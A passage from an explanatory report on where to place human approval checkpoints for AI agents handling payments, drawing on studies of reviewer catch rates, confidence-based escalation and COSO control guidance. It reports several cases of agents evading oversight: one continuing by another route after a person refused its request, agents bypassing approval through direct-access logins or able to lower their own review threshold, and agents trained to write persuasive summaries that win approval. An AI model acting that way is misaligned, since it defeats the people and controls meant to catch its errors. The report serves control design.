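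Factories have a similar problem when one stage blocks access to the work of another. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, gives the example of a circuit board that may be impractical to inspect once it is inside a laptop. Raviv's method finds the cheapest plan among those that inspect the board before that point.

The break-even rule leads to much the same answer for payments, but it also accounts for the size of the loss. In the bank-details example, checking before payment saves an average of $80 per change. If a reviewer instead checks a day after payment, catches the same 80% of mistakes, and can recover 40% of the money, the average saving falls to $32 (0.005 × 0.8 × $8,000). Making the process wait therefore saves $48 more per change, while the false alarms cost only about $0.50. If the bank could always return all the money, waiting would save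 nothing extra and would only cause delay.

A gate, where a person must approve a step before it runs, is better than an equally good review afterwards when p × r × U is greater than the extra cost of waiting. Here p is the chance that the step is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and U is the part of the loss that nobody can recover afterwards. Some irreversible steps don't justify a gate because the possible loss is small. If an agent sends a $40 payment to the wrong supplier, the company can't lose much more than $40. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, a $3 check on such payments would save money only if more than about 9% of them were wrong.

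The best place for a human checkpoint may also be earlier than the irreversible step. A clerk can easily undo a change to a supplier's account number, but one wrong change can misdirect every later payment. If a supplier sends 50 invoices a year and changes banks once in ten years, one phone call to confirm the change can replace account checks on 500 payments. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay into a new account. If it can type an account number directly into a payment, the checkpoint has to be at the payment.

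A delay can sometimes replace an approval step, as with the 48-hour wait in Railway's dashboard. A payments office could hold the first payment to any new account for a day, tell the supplier's known contact about the change, and release the money if nobody objects. The delay takes less of a reviewer's time than an approval, but it protects the company only if somebody reads the message.

### Harm from many small mistakes

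Putting gates only before large, irreversible actions could fail to prevent most of the harm. Suppose the company in the earlier example codes 100,000 invoices a year and changes 400 sets of bank details. At the invented error rates, small, reversible coding mistakes would cost $60,000 a year (2,000 mistakes at $30), more than the $40,000 lost to wrong bank details (two mistakes at $20,000).

But a gate is still a bad way to deal with them, because having a person approve every code would cost about $325,000 a year and save $36,000. Checking all the bank changes would cost about $2,600 and save $32,000. The total harm from a type of mistake shows whether the company should do something about it, but not whether each case should wait for a person.

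Checking a sample is much cheaper. A review of 500 coded invoices would cost $1,500. About ten would be wrong, and a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes would find six. Suppose four of those six are repairs that the agent recorded as new equipment. If that confusion causes half of all coding mistakes, correcting the agent's instructions could save up to $30,000 a year. The saving would be much smaller if the mistakes had no common cause.

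A single mistake in an agent's instructions can affect thousands of cases. Suppose a new coding rule will apply to 5,000 invoices, and an error in it could cost $30 per invoice. The possible loss is $150,000. If there is a 2% chance that the rule is wrong and a 60% chance that a reviewer would catch the error, a check is worth $1,800 on average, which could pay for a couple of days of somebody's time. So a company might reasonably let an agent code invoices alone but require approval for any change to the rules it follows.

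Robodebt shows how hard it can be to judge whether a mistake is reversible. The government could refund money it had wrongly collected, so an official might have classed each debt notice as reversible, but some of the people who received one were permanently harmed. A company that counts only its own losses in S could make the same mistake with customers or suppliers, for example when a small firm can't pay its staff because an agent has held up its invoice. A mistake can also be reversed only if somebody finds it, so wrong ledger codes will remain if nobody checks them.

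### Choosing cases by the agent's confidence

The calculation so far assumes that all cases at a step are alike. In practice, the agent is less certain about some cases than others, and a company can send only those to a person. This kind of exception queue is called confidence-based escalation.

Reviewing only the cases the agent is unsure about can make a check worthwhile that would otherwise lose money. Suppose the agent is unsure about 5% of its ledger codes, and a quarter of these are wrong. Reviewing a doubtful code saves $4.50 on average (0.25 × 0.6 × $30) and costs about $3.20, whereas reviewing every code would cost more than it saves. The other 95% would go unreviewed, but only about 0.8% of those codes would be wrong.

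Escalation therefore depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in *READY or Not* (2026), using 16 agent systems and 750 cases from a medical audit. In a typical case, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searched the patient's records, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts above a chosen confidence level were accepted without review, and the rest went to a person. The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's level and the other half to test it.

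Without any review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the verdicts right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of the cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right verdict and one wrong one, it had been more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Neither was very good at this, since guessing would give 50%.

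The difference in how many cases need review also depends on the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen needed a person to review 61.9% of its cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. Qwen tended to repeat the same few confidence percentages, so the only usable cut-off sent far more cases to review than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different percentages and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

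No doctors reviewed the cases in this experiment, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of them right. Sonnet 5's plan would still meet the target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need about 81%. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. This is largely a result of the set-up, because the researchers' five-point safety margin raised the requirement to 90%, the same accuracy they had assumed for reviewers.

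A cut-off that worked on past cases may also fail on new ones. With a person reviewing only 10.9% of the cases, the model GLM-5.2 had an estimated result of 76.2%, just above the 76% target. But with 375 test cases, the true figure could easily have been below the target, so Chatrath and colleagues did not count it as a success. A company choosing a cut-off should leave a similar margin and test the cut-off on cases it didn't use to choose it.

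The largest weakness of escalation is that it misses cases where the agent is confident but wrong. The published figures imply that about 16% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that skipped review were wrong. In a payments office, fraud is especially likely to be among these errors, because a fraudster's second email can make the agent more confident. A gate on all changes of bank details avoids this problem because every change goes to a person, however confident the agent is.

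### What a sample can and can't do

A company can learn from a random sample how often the agent is wrong when it is confident, which it can't learn from the escalated cases. This is the main reason to check a sample even though Lindsay and Bishop's result seems to rule it out. They assumed that the factory already knew its error rates, but a company finds its rates by checking a sample. It can combine sampling with escalation, as the insurance team that Pan and colleagues interviewed did.

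Sampling works much less well for rare and expensive mistakes. If the company makes 400 changes of bank details a year and two of them are wrong, a 5% sample will include a wrong one about once every ten years. The company also can't easily use a sample to show that the check is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the changes are wrong, a reviewer would have to examine about 600, or a year and a half of changes, and find no mistakes. By then the company may well have switched to another model and would have to start counting again. For ledger codes, the same 600 checks would cover less than 1% of a year's invoices, so a reviewer could repeat them after every change to the agent.

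## Do people at a checkpoint catch the errors?

The worked examples so far assumed that reviewers catch 60% or 80% of errors. In experiments with AI agents, people have usually done worse. They caught about 50% of the wrong answers in one study, 40% of the hidden programming errors in another, and about 14% of the dangerous commands in a third. They were often confident in their judgment even when they missed an error.

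Reviewers missed errors long before AI agents existed. Two mistakes at Citibank show how several people can approve something none of them intended.

### Two mistakes at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million instead, almost all of it the bank's own money. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's software, Flexcube, required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying its loans in full, then send the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account".

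Citibank required three people to approve the payment. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the case, found that one contractor entered it, a second checked it and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to enter the wash account in three fields. They filled in only one, and all three believed this was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning would have seemed normal.

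If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors (0.2³) get past all of them. At Citibank, all three reviewers had the same mistaken belief about the software, so their reviews were not independent. A fourth person with that belief would probably have approved the payment too. A screen showing "$894 million will leave the bank" would have given any of them a good chance of noticing the error, even without understanding the three fields.

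Staff discovered the mistake the next day, after the lenders had received the money. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and in 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling, and Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December 2022.

The second mistake, at Citigroup in April 2024, ended much better. The bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.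 Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) adds that no money left the bank.

Two people missed the $81 trillion error at Citi, even though an amount that large should be easy to spot. They dealt with the transaction itself, while the third person caught the error by seeing its effect on the balances. Citi could reverse it because it was an entry between two of the bank's own ledger accounts. Citi says that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving, even though the approval failed. With Revlon, the late discovery led to more than two years of litigation.

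These two cases don't show how often a second or third approver helps. Measuring that requires experiments in which the researchers know which items contain errors.

### Finding errors in an agent's work

For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps in a trace of text and screenshots.

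In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This estimate appeared in the trace among many other steps, but only three of the six participants noticed it, and none of those three reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

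The second study tried three shorter ways of presenting the work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements for the answer, along with the assumptions behind it. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations suggest that the format also mattered. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but omits most of the details that could contain an error.

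For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new interface with the old one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
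| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

People's confidence changed more than their accuracy. With the old interface, they were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. One likely reason is that the new interface's checklist put a green tick beside each requirement that was met according to the agent's trace, without checking whether the trace was correct.

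The numbers are small, and the participants could search the web for the answers themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Still, a company should not assume that its approvers will catch more errors if it gives them a tidy summary with ticks.

### Checking the wrong thing

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when they check an agent's work and still miss the error. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and had a "silent" error that passed the tests in two. The researchers told participants in advance that the tests covered only basic functions.

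One task was to write a program that totals a member's charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know something was wrong. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error.

The table follows the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results.

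| What the participant did | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more errors by other routes, which makes 28 of 71, or 39%. They made some additional check in more than 90% of the tasks, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. Checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code, led to more misses than any other cause. In five cases people had the evidence on their screens and misread it. Participants failed to correct 43 errors, and for 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

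People who corrected the error spent almost twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), although making the correction may account for some of the difference. They also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measures reviewers by their activity could therefore reward those who miss errors.

Correction rates varied widely with the error. Participants corrected 75% of the errors in the billing program but only 8% in a program called Conflicts. A reviewer probably has no single catch rate, so a payments office would have to measure separate rates for duplicate invoices, wrong cost codes and false bank details.

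### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewing finished work differs from approving an action before it happens. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code it produces. Likewise, an accountant could find every ledger entry correct without knowing that the agent had emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger.

Anthropic ran an experiment on approvals that helped persuade it to replace permission prompts with an automated check. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

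143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate did not change.

Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result. The testers also had little to lose in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, the testers' catch rate was so low that people could do considerably better in real work and still miss most dangerous requests.

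The three studies gave people different reasons to be suspicious. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin's team, half the answers were wrong and people's only task was to judge them. In Anthropic's experiment, one bad request arrived among many harmless ones. An approval gate in a payments office is more like Anthropic's experiment, since perhaps one payment in 200 is wrong. But an experienced payments clerk knows the suppliers and may have to explain a loss to a manager.

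### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewers can miss errors for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even a well-rested expert on the first case of the day. The participants who accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable showed automation bias. Anchoring is a related effect in which people who see the computer's answer before forming their own stay too close to it.

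Approval fatigue is a loss of attention that builds up over many requests. Taking a break or getting fewer requests should help, but neither would do much about automation bias.

Losing a skill takes months or years. A clerk who no longer matches invoices may forget what a suspicious one looks like, and a new clerk may never learn. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that machines take over the routine work and leave people to handle the rare failures with less practice. Clerks might regain the skill through regular practice, but not through rest.

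The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers with long sessions may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Fatigue can't explain why testers caught only 17% near the start. Automation bias may be part of the reason, along with a lack of knowledge or the low stakes.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change over months. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews, the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. In the same projects over the same period, approval of changes written by people fell, so the reviewers had not become more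 lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the period. Without a measure of code quality, the study can't show whether reviewers became habituated or responded sensibly to better code. Also, 28% of reviewers became less likely to approve.

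The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are more telling. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. The reports don't show how often people used that setting without trouble.

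There is less evidence on whether using agents makes people lose skill. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners corrected 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Skill seems to matter a great deal, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. It doesn't show that anyone had lost skill by using agents, and people who often delegated work to agents did neither better nor worse than the rest. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 people with experience of coding agents, and 12 were worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Their worries are a reason to measure the loss, but a survey of worries can't show whether it has happened.

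### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reliable oversight needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. In their account, supervising an agent wears down attention in the short term, partly because the agent produces more material than anyone can read, and delegating the work erodes knowledge and judgement over a longer period. The more capable the agent becomes, the less often it needs help and the less prepared the person is to give it. They conclude that companies should design agents and jobs around the reviewer's limits, instead of adding a reviewer at the end.

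The first premise looks sound, given how much better the skilled programmers did. The second has reasonable support from Anthropic's experiment and weaker support from the code reviews. The third rests mostly on research about other kinds of automation and on people's accounts of their own experience. It may well be true, but nobody has followed payments clerks or programmers for a year and measured how many of an agent's errors they catch at the start and at the end.

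There is also some evidence against the slogan. Dissanayake's participants worked in two rounds and saw their results after the first. They corrected 28% of the silent errors in round one and 51% in round two. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were more relevant and they interpreted what they found better. Practice with the tasks may account for part of the improvement. People don't always get worse at supervising an agent within a session, and finding out what they missed may help them get better.

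Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads well, the agent may learn to write persuasive summaries instead of doing better work. The paper doesn't measure this risk. A company could reduce it by judging its agent on audited results, such as whether the right supplier received the right amount, rather than on how often clerks clicked Approve.

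Mitchell and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for someone to read, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, which is harder to follow. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They doubt this, and the checklist experiment supports them, since a clearer interface made people faster and more confident but no better at catching wrong answers.

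### Remedies for weak review

Asking people less often should reduce fatigue, but it helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several policies for choosing when to ask, and the best one depended on how quickly people were assumed to tire. The approvers were AI models, so the simulation doesn't show how people would behave. Of the 21 users surveyed for *Hedwig*, 11 preferred to check in at important milestones. One such milestone might be approving a plan, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that even experienced developers may assume the agent will do what its plan says. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing agents during configuration and planning and continue with later checks, so plan approval probably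 shouldn't be the only checkpoint.

Approval requests can also be clearer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that with a prompt such as "Allow this action?" alone, people have to guess what they are approving. Showing the raw command helps those who can read it, but even they may not know its effect. In 31 of the 290 file incidents, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but the script could contain almost anything.

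A better approval request would show the action's real effect, taken from the system that will carry it out, not from the agent's summary. For a payment, this could be the amount leaving the bank, the receiving account and whether the company has paid that account before. The Revlon payment and the restaurant order both suggest that this would help. The evidence so far comes from failures like these and from simulations, so a trial with human approvers would be valuable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also telling people whether they could undo the action.

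Refusing a request may not be enough to stop the agent either. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a clerk refuses a payment to an unfamiliar account, the payment system should block all payments to that account so that the agent can't make the payment another way.

A good way for a manager to measure a reviewer's attention is to plant a few false cases in the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method, and both Anthropic and Dissanayake's team used it in their experiments. A manager needs a fair number of planted cases to learn much about one person. If a clerk catches 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The company also has to make sure the system can't pay a false invoice that the clerk misses.

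Planted errors may also improve attention, but this is less certain. Participants did better in Dissanayake's second round, just after learning which errors they had missed, which is encouraging. But the effect of seeing an agent fail may wear off quickly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that reminders need to be frequent.

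These studies offer no direct evidence for rotating reviewers. Yu and colleagues suggest it so that no one person reviews too many of an agent's changes, but did not test it. Moving people to other work could relieve fatigue and keep their skills in use. It could also remove from the checkpoint the clerk who knows that a supplier has used the same bank for ten years.

The strongest evidence is for using a second AI model as the first reviewer. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. In the most effective group of designs, a separate model examined the finished work from a fresh start, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent. These designs raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark, where they cost 13–25% more, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points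 on another, at almost no extra cost. Making the agent recheck its own work generally helped less, and the strictest versions cost 60–76% more on the first benchmark.

The second model needs some independence from the first. In Anthropic's shop, the agent acting as chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved far too many requests. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer could have caught most of the failures in their 95 runs by reading evidence the agents had ignored, but they did not test this. Zhang's experiments also involved code, which a reviewer can run. Checking whether a supplier really changed banks is harder, and a second model that reads the same forged email may reach the same wrong conclusion.

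Putting a person after the automated reviewer may add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and people had refused only six of them. Together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The person would add more if they had information the classifier lacks, for example from a call to the supplier.

### How much can one reviewer handle?

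Suppose an agent prepares 240 payments a day, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $1,000. The company then loses an average of $1,200 a day. A reviewer costs $60 an hour and can review payments for six hours a day, which costs $360. The table applies the break-even rule to these invented numbers and leaves out false alarms.

| Arrangement | Minutes per payment | Cost per day | Losses within reach per day | Catch rate needed |
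|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks all 240 | 1.5 | $360 | $1,200 | 30% |
| Four reviewers check all 240 | 6 | $1,440 | $1,200 | Over 100% |
| One reviewer checks the 60 most doubtful | 6 | $360 | $840 | 43% |

The first arrangement needs the lowest catch rate, but a reviewer with 90 seconds per payment may not reach it. At the 13.6% catch rate measured in Anthropic's experiment, the review would cost $360 a day and prevent about $163 of losses. Hiring three more people would give everyone time to check properly, but their wages would exceed all the losses they could prevent.

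The third arrangement assumes that a second model can pick out 60 payments containing 70% of the errors. The required catch rate rises to 43%, because the other 30% of errors never reach the reviewer. But a reviewer with six minutes per payment can open the order, look up the account and perhaps call the supplier. If they catch 54%, the rate in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin's team, they prevent about $454 of losses a day, which covers the cost of the review. That rate comes from a different kind of work, so the company should measure its own reviewers' rate with planted errors.

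A checkpoint that misses most errors can still be worth having when the possible loss is large. In the earlier bank-details example, a checkpoint that caught only 13.6% of errors would pay for itself, but the company would still lose about $35,000 of the $40,000 at risk each year. It would gain far more by having the reviewer call a phone number already on file than by adding a second person to look at the same screen.

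## How should approval rights be divided when agents do the work?

A company can limit the damage from an unnoticed error in a payment by ensuring that whoever makes the error can't also complete the payment. Accountants have long applied this principle to employees, but it is harder to apply to agents. One agent can do work that several departments used to share, and two agents that look separate may run on the same model and log in with the same password.

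### COSO's guidance on bots and on generative AI

Most companies that design such controls start from a framework by COSO, a joint initiative of five accounting and auditing organisations. The current version, from 2013, has five components, which are detailed in 17 principles. The control environment covers who is responsible for what, such as which manager owns the supplier records. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, such as a forged change of bank details. Control activities are the checks themselves. Information and communication means getting the right facts to the people who need them, and monitoring means finding out whether the checks still work.

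COSO has since applied the framework to bots and to generative AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) assumes that a bot repeats structured tasks by fixed rules. Its 14 control requirements mostly concern which bots the company has, who can change them and whether they run on schedule. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) assumes instead that the software's output is probabilistic and can be wrong even when it sounds confident. It therefore recommends treating each output as a claim that needs evidence.

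| | Bots (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What can change its behaviour | Mainly an edit to the bot or to the programs it uses | Also a new model from the vendor, new instructions or new source data |
| Changes that need approval | The bot's code and set-up | Also instructions, confidence thresholds and the documents the AI searches |
| How the company checks the work | Regular tests, error logs and alerts when a bot departs from its schedule | Also human review of doubtful cases and samples, and comparison with other models |
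| Duties to keep apart | Developing a change and putting it into live use | Also configuring the AI and approving its output |

The 2026 guidance adds to the older controls, so a company still needs passwords, backups and a list of what it is running. Restricting access to a bot's code gives a company a good deal of control over what the bot does, but an agent may behave differently after its vendor updates the model. COSO wants companies to reassess the risk before such an update affects their work, which may require a contract that obliges the vendor to give notice.

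Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to build on COSO's 2013 framework and not to treat the new guidance as a rulebook. That seems right, because COSO illustrates its controls with short examples and doesn't measure how well they work.

### Agents that decide where the work goes

COSO gives separate advice on agents that coordinate several steps and decide who or what handles a case next. It recommends that each such workflow have a "process steward", a role close to that of a process owner, and written rules on which changes to the workflow need approval. In COSO's example, an agent sends audit documents to reviewers based on their expertise, but sends an important one to a junior employee because it was labeled incorrectly. The steward then adds a second check before the agent can route high-risk documents.

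Routing can also create a hidden conflict of duties. Suppose a buyer orders office chairs, and an agent sends delivery queries to whoever has the shortest queue. If that person is the same buyer, they confirm the arrival of goods they ordered themselves. Nobody has changed the buyer's permissions or broken a rule, but one person now has two duties that the company meant to separate.

COSO recommends simulating a routing change before it goes live, getting approval from more than one person, and writing down the expected routes so that staff can spot departures from them. A payments office could run last month's 1,000 invoices through the new routing and count how often the same person ordered the goods and confirmed their arrival. But an agent may route the same invoice differently the next time, so one clean simulation is weak evidence that later runs will be clean. A safer control would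 be for the ledger to reject any confirmation from the person who placed the order, whichever route the agent chose.

COSO also asks companies to match the amount of human review to the risk, considering how much harm an error could do, how fast the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. The break-even rule for checkpoints accounts for the size of the loss, but companies need to consider speed separately. A clerk who misunderstands a tax rule might post a few hundred wrong entries before the monthly review, while an agent could post that many in an afternoon.

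### When does an approval rely on the AI?

A manager may sign off after checking the work, or after only reading what the AI wrote about it. COSO separates the two by testing for "reliance", meaning that a company's managers depend on the AI's output as part of their evidence that a financial control works.

COSO gives two examples about journal entries, the records that put amounts into the ledger. In the first, which counts as reliance on the AI, AI matches the entries to their supporting documents, and managers approve the posting after looking only at the AI's output. In the second, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and documents the review, so it doesn't count as reliance.

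A person approves the entries in both examples, so a process chart would probably show the same "human approval" box for each. The examples differ in whether that person looks at anything the AI didn't produce. A treasurer who releases a payment run after reading the agent's summary is relying on the agent, unless they also open the invoices and delivery records.

When a company relies on AI, COSO expects it to document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, resolve the exceptions and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. COSO accepts less evidence when the company doesn't rely on AI.

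The test seems too lenient about sampling. If an accountant repeats the matching for 25 of 1,000 entries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%, and the company still depends on the AI for the other 975 entries, whatever COSO calls the arrangement. A sample of 300 with no mistakes would be much more reassuring, since it would put the rate below about 1%.

### Who may change the threshold?

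In another COSO example, an agent reconciles accounts and posts a match by itself only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no company policy. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several parties, a record of the decision, a sample of postings after the change and continued monitoring of the model.

The effect of a small change in the threshold shows why these requirements make sense. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 items a month. With a threshold of 95%, it posts 7,000 and sends 3,000 to people. A manager proposes lowering the threshold to 90%, which would let the agent post another 1,500 and halve the queue. If 4% of those 1,500 are wrong, the company will post 60 more wrong entries every month, and nobody will have approved them individually.

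The manager who runs the queue has a reason to want it shorter. COSO doesn't specify who the other approvers should be, but an accountant who is responsible for the ledger and a reviewer who knows what the queue catches would be sensible choices. The agent should have no access to the threshold setting, because it could remove its own checkpoint by lowering the threshold.

The sample after the change should come from the 1,500 items that used to go to a person. If a reviewer checks 200 of those, about eight will be wrong. If the reviewer instead checks 200 of all 8,500 automatic postings, only about 35 will come from those 1,500, and one or two of the 35 will be wrong. The reviewer could easily conclude that the change was harmless.

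COSO also warns of "threshold creep". A company might lower a threshold from 95% to 93%, then to 91%, with each step looking minor. Comparing each proposed threshold with the original, as well as the current one, would make the drift easier to see.

Switching to a new model can have the same effect as changing the threshold. Chatrath and colleagues found that two equally accurate models could need very different amounts of human review because they expressed confidence differently. A company should therefore test a new model as it would test a new threshold, even if the threshold is still 95%.

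### Dividing the five payment steps

An agent that can both change bank details (step 1) and release money (step 5) is as dangerous as an employee who can do both. Suppose a payment fails because the supplier's bank rejects it. The agent searches the company's email for an explanation, finds a fraudster's message with a new account number, updates the record and pays again. The agent is only trying to finish its task, but because it controls both steps, the fraudster has to deceive just one party to get the money.

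KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that agents can undermine segregation of duties by combining several roles in a single process. Adding agents doesn't necessarily help. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examines how many parties must act together to bring about a result such as a payment. If a second agent receives the same powers as the first, the number is still one, because either agent can make the payment alone. The number rises to two only if neither can complete the payment without the other.

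Two agents' duties are also not separate in practice if the agents share a login, because the payment system can't check whether the agent releasing the money is the one that changed the account. KPMG adds that shared logins weaken the audit trail. The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own login and only the access its task requires.

Agents that share instructions can also be fooled by the same evidence. Suppose both agents have been told to confirm an account number against the supplier's latest email, and that email is forged. The supplier-records agent accepts the number, then the payment agent checks the same email and agrees. The company has two approvals from two logins, both based on one forged email. If both agents run on the same model, they may also misread a genuine document in the same way.

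An agent that manages other agents also needs limits. If it can order one agent to change an account and another to pay into it, it controls both duties without performing either. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, lets an agent grant rights to agents it creates but never to itself, and reserves some approvals for people. In a payments office, the managing agent should not hold both the right to change accounts and the right to pay into them, because it could grant one to each of two agents and direct them both.

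An approval also has to cover every way an agent can move money. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives a software example, in which an agent proposes changes to a program and waits for a person to accept them. The agent can skip the approval if its login also lets it change the program directly. The paper's design therefore restricts the login to a channel that checks for approval first.

An approval should also apply only to what the person saw. Suppose a treasurer approves a $12,000 payment to a supplier at 10:00 and the supplier's account number changes at 10:05. If the approval specifies only the supplier and the amount, the money goes to the new account. L3M avoids a similar problem with programs by requiring each approval to specify the file's exact contents. A payment approval could specify the invoice, amount and account, and lapse if any of them changed.

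The table shows one way to divide the rights. "Propose" means preparing an action, and "execute" means carrying it out once any required approval has been given.

| Step | Propose | Approve | Execute | Change the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up the supplier or change its bank details | Supplier-records agent | Clerk, after calling a number already on file | Supplier database | Head of procurement and a systems administrator |
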